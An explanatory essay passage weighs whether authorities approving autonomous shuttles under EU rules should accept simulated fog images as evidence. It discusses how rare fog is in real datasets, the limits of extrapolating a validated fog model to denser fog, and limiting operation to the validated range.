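The practical case for accepting simulated evidence is strong. In the American dataset BDD100K, 23 of 10,000 labelled images show fog. If fog were equally rare in a shuttle's daily work, the manufacturer would need about 1.3 million encounters with pedestrians to collect 3,000 in fog. A major software update could force the manufacturer to start again, whereas a computer can rerun 3,000 artificial images overnight. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage with real people. An authority that refused all simulated evidence would have less evidence about such cases and no better evidence in its place.

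The opposing argument is that authorities most need simulation for severe conditions, where engineers have more difficulty checking it than in mild ones. The EU regulation requires enough validation scenarios for a toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A manufacturer can give reasons to expect this, but measurements from inside the scope cannot prove it.

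The simple fog equation leaves out repeated scattering. This omission hardly matters in the validated range but may matter in denser fog, where light meets droplets more often. Light crossing 50 metres of fog meets a droplet 0.5 times on average when the optical range is 300 metres, and three times when it is 50 metres. Published comparisons with real weather do not resolve this uncertainty, because they mostly cover mild rain and a few fog scenes.

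The first argument is stronger when a manufacturer is looking for weaknesses, because the search can extrapolate freely if someone checks each suspected failure. The second is stronger when the manufacturer wants to prove safety. It could then avoid extrapolating by limiting the vehicle's operation to the validated range. The EU regulation already provides for vehicles that slow down or stop safely in adverse weather or at the edge of their design domain. The shuttle in the example could operate until the optical range fell to 150 metres plus a safety margin, and stop in denser fog. Its manufacturer would then have to show that the shuttle recognises when fog is too dense, which is easier to test in a fog chamber than the detection of every pedestrian.

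Outsiders cannot easily tell how authorities have applied these principles to artificial hazard images, because the EU regulation requires manufacturers to give the simulation handbook to the authority but not to publish it. Simulated images may count as evidence under the rules, but the rules do not show whether any approval has depended on them.
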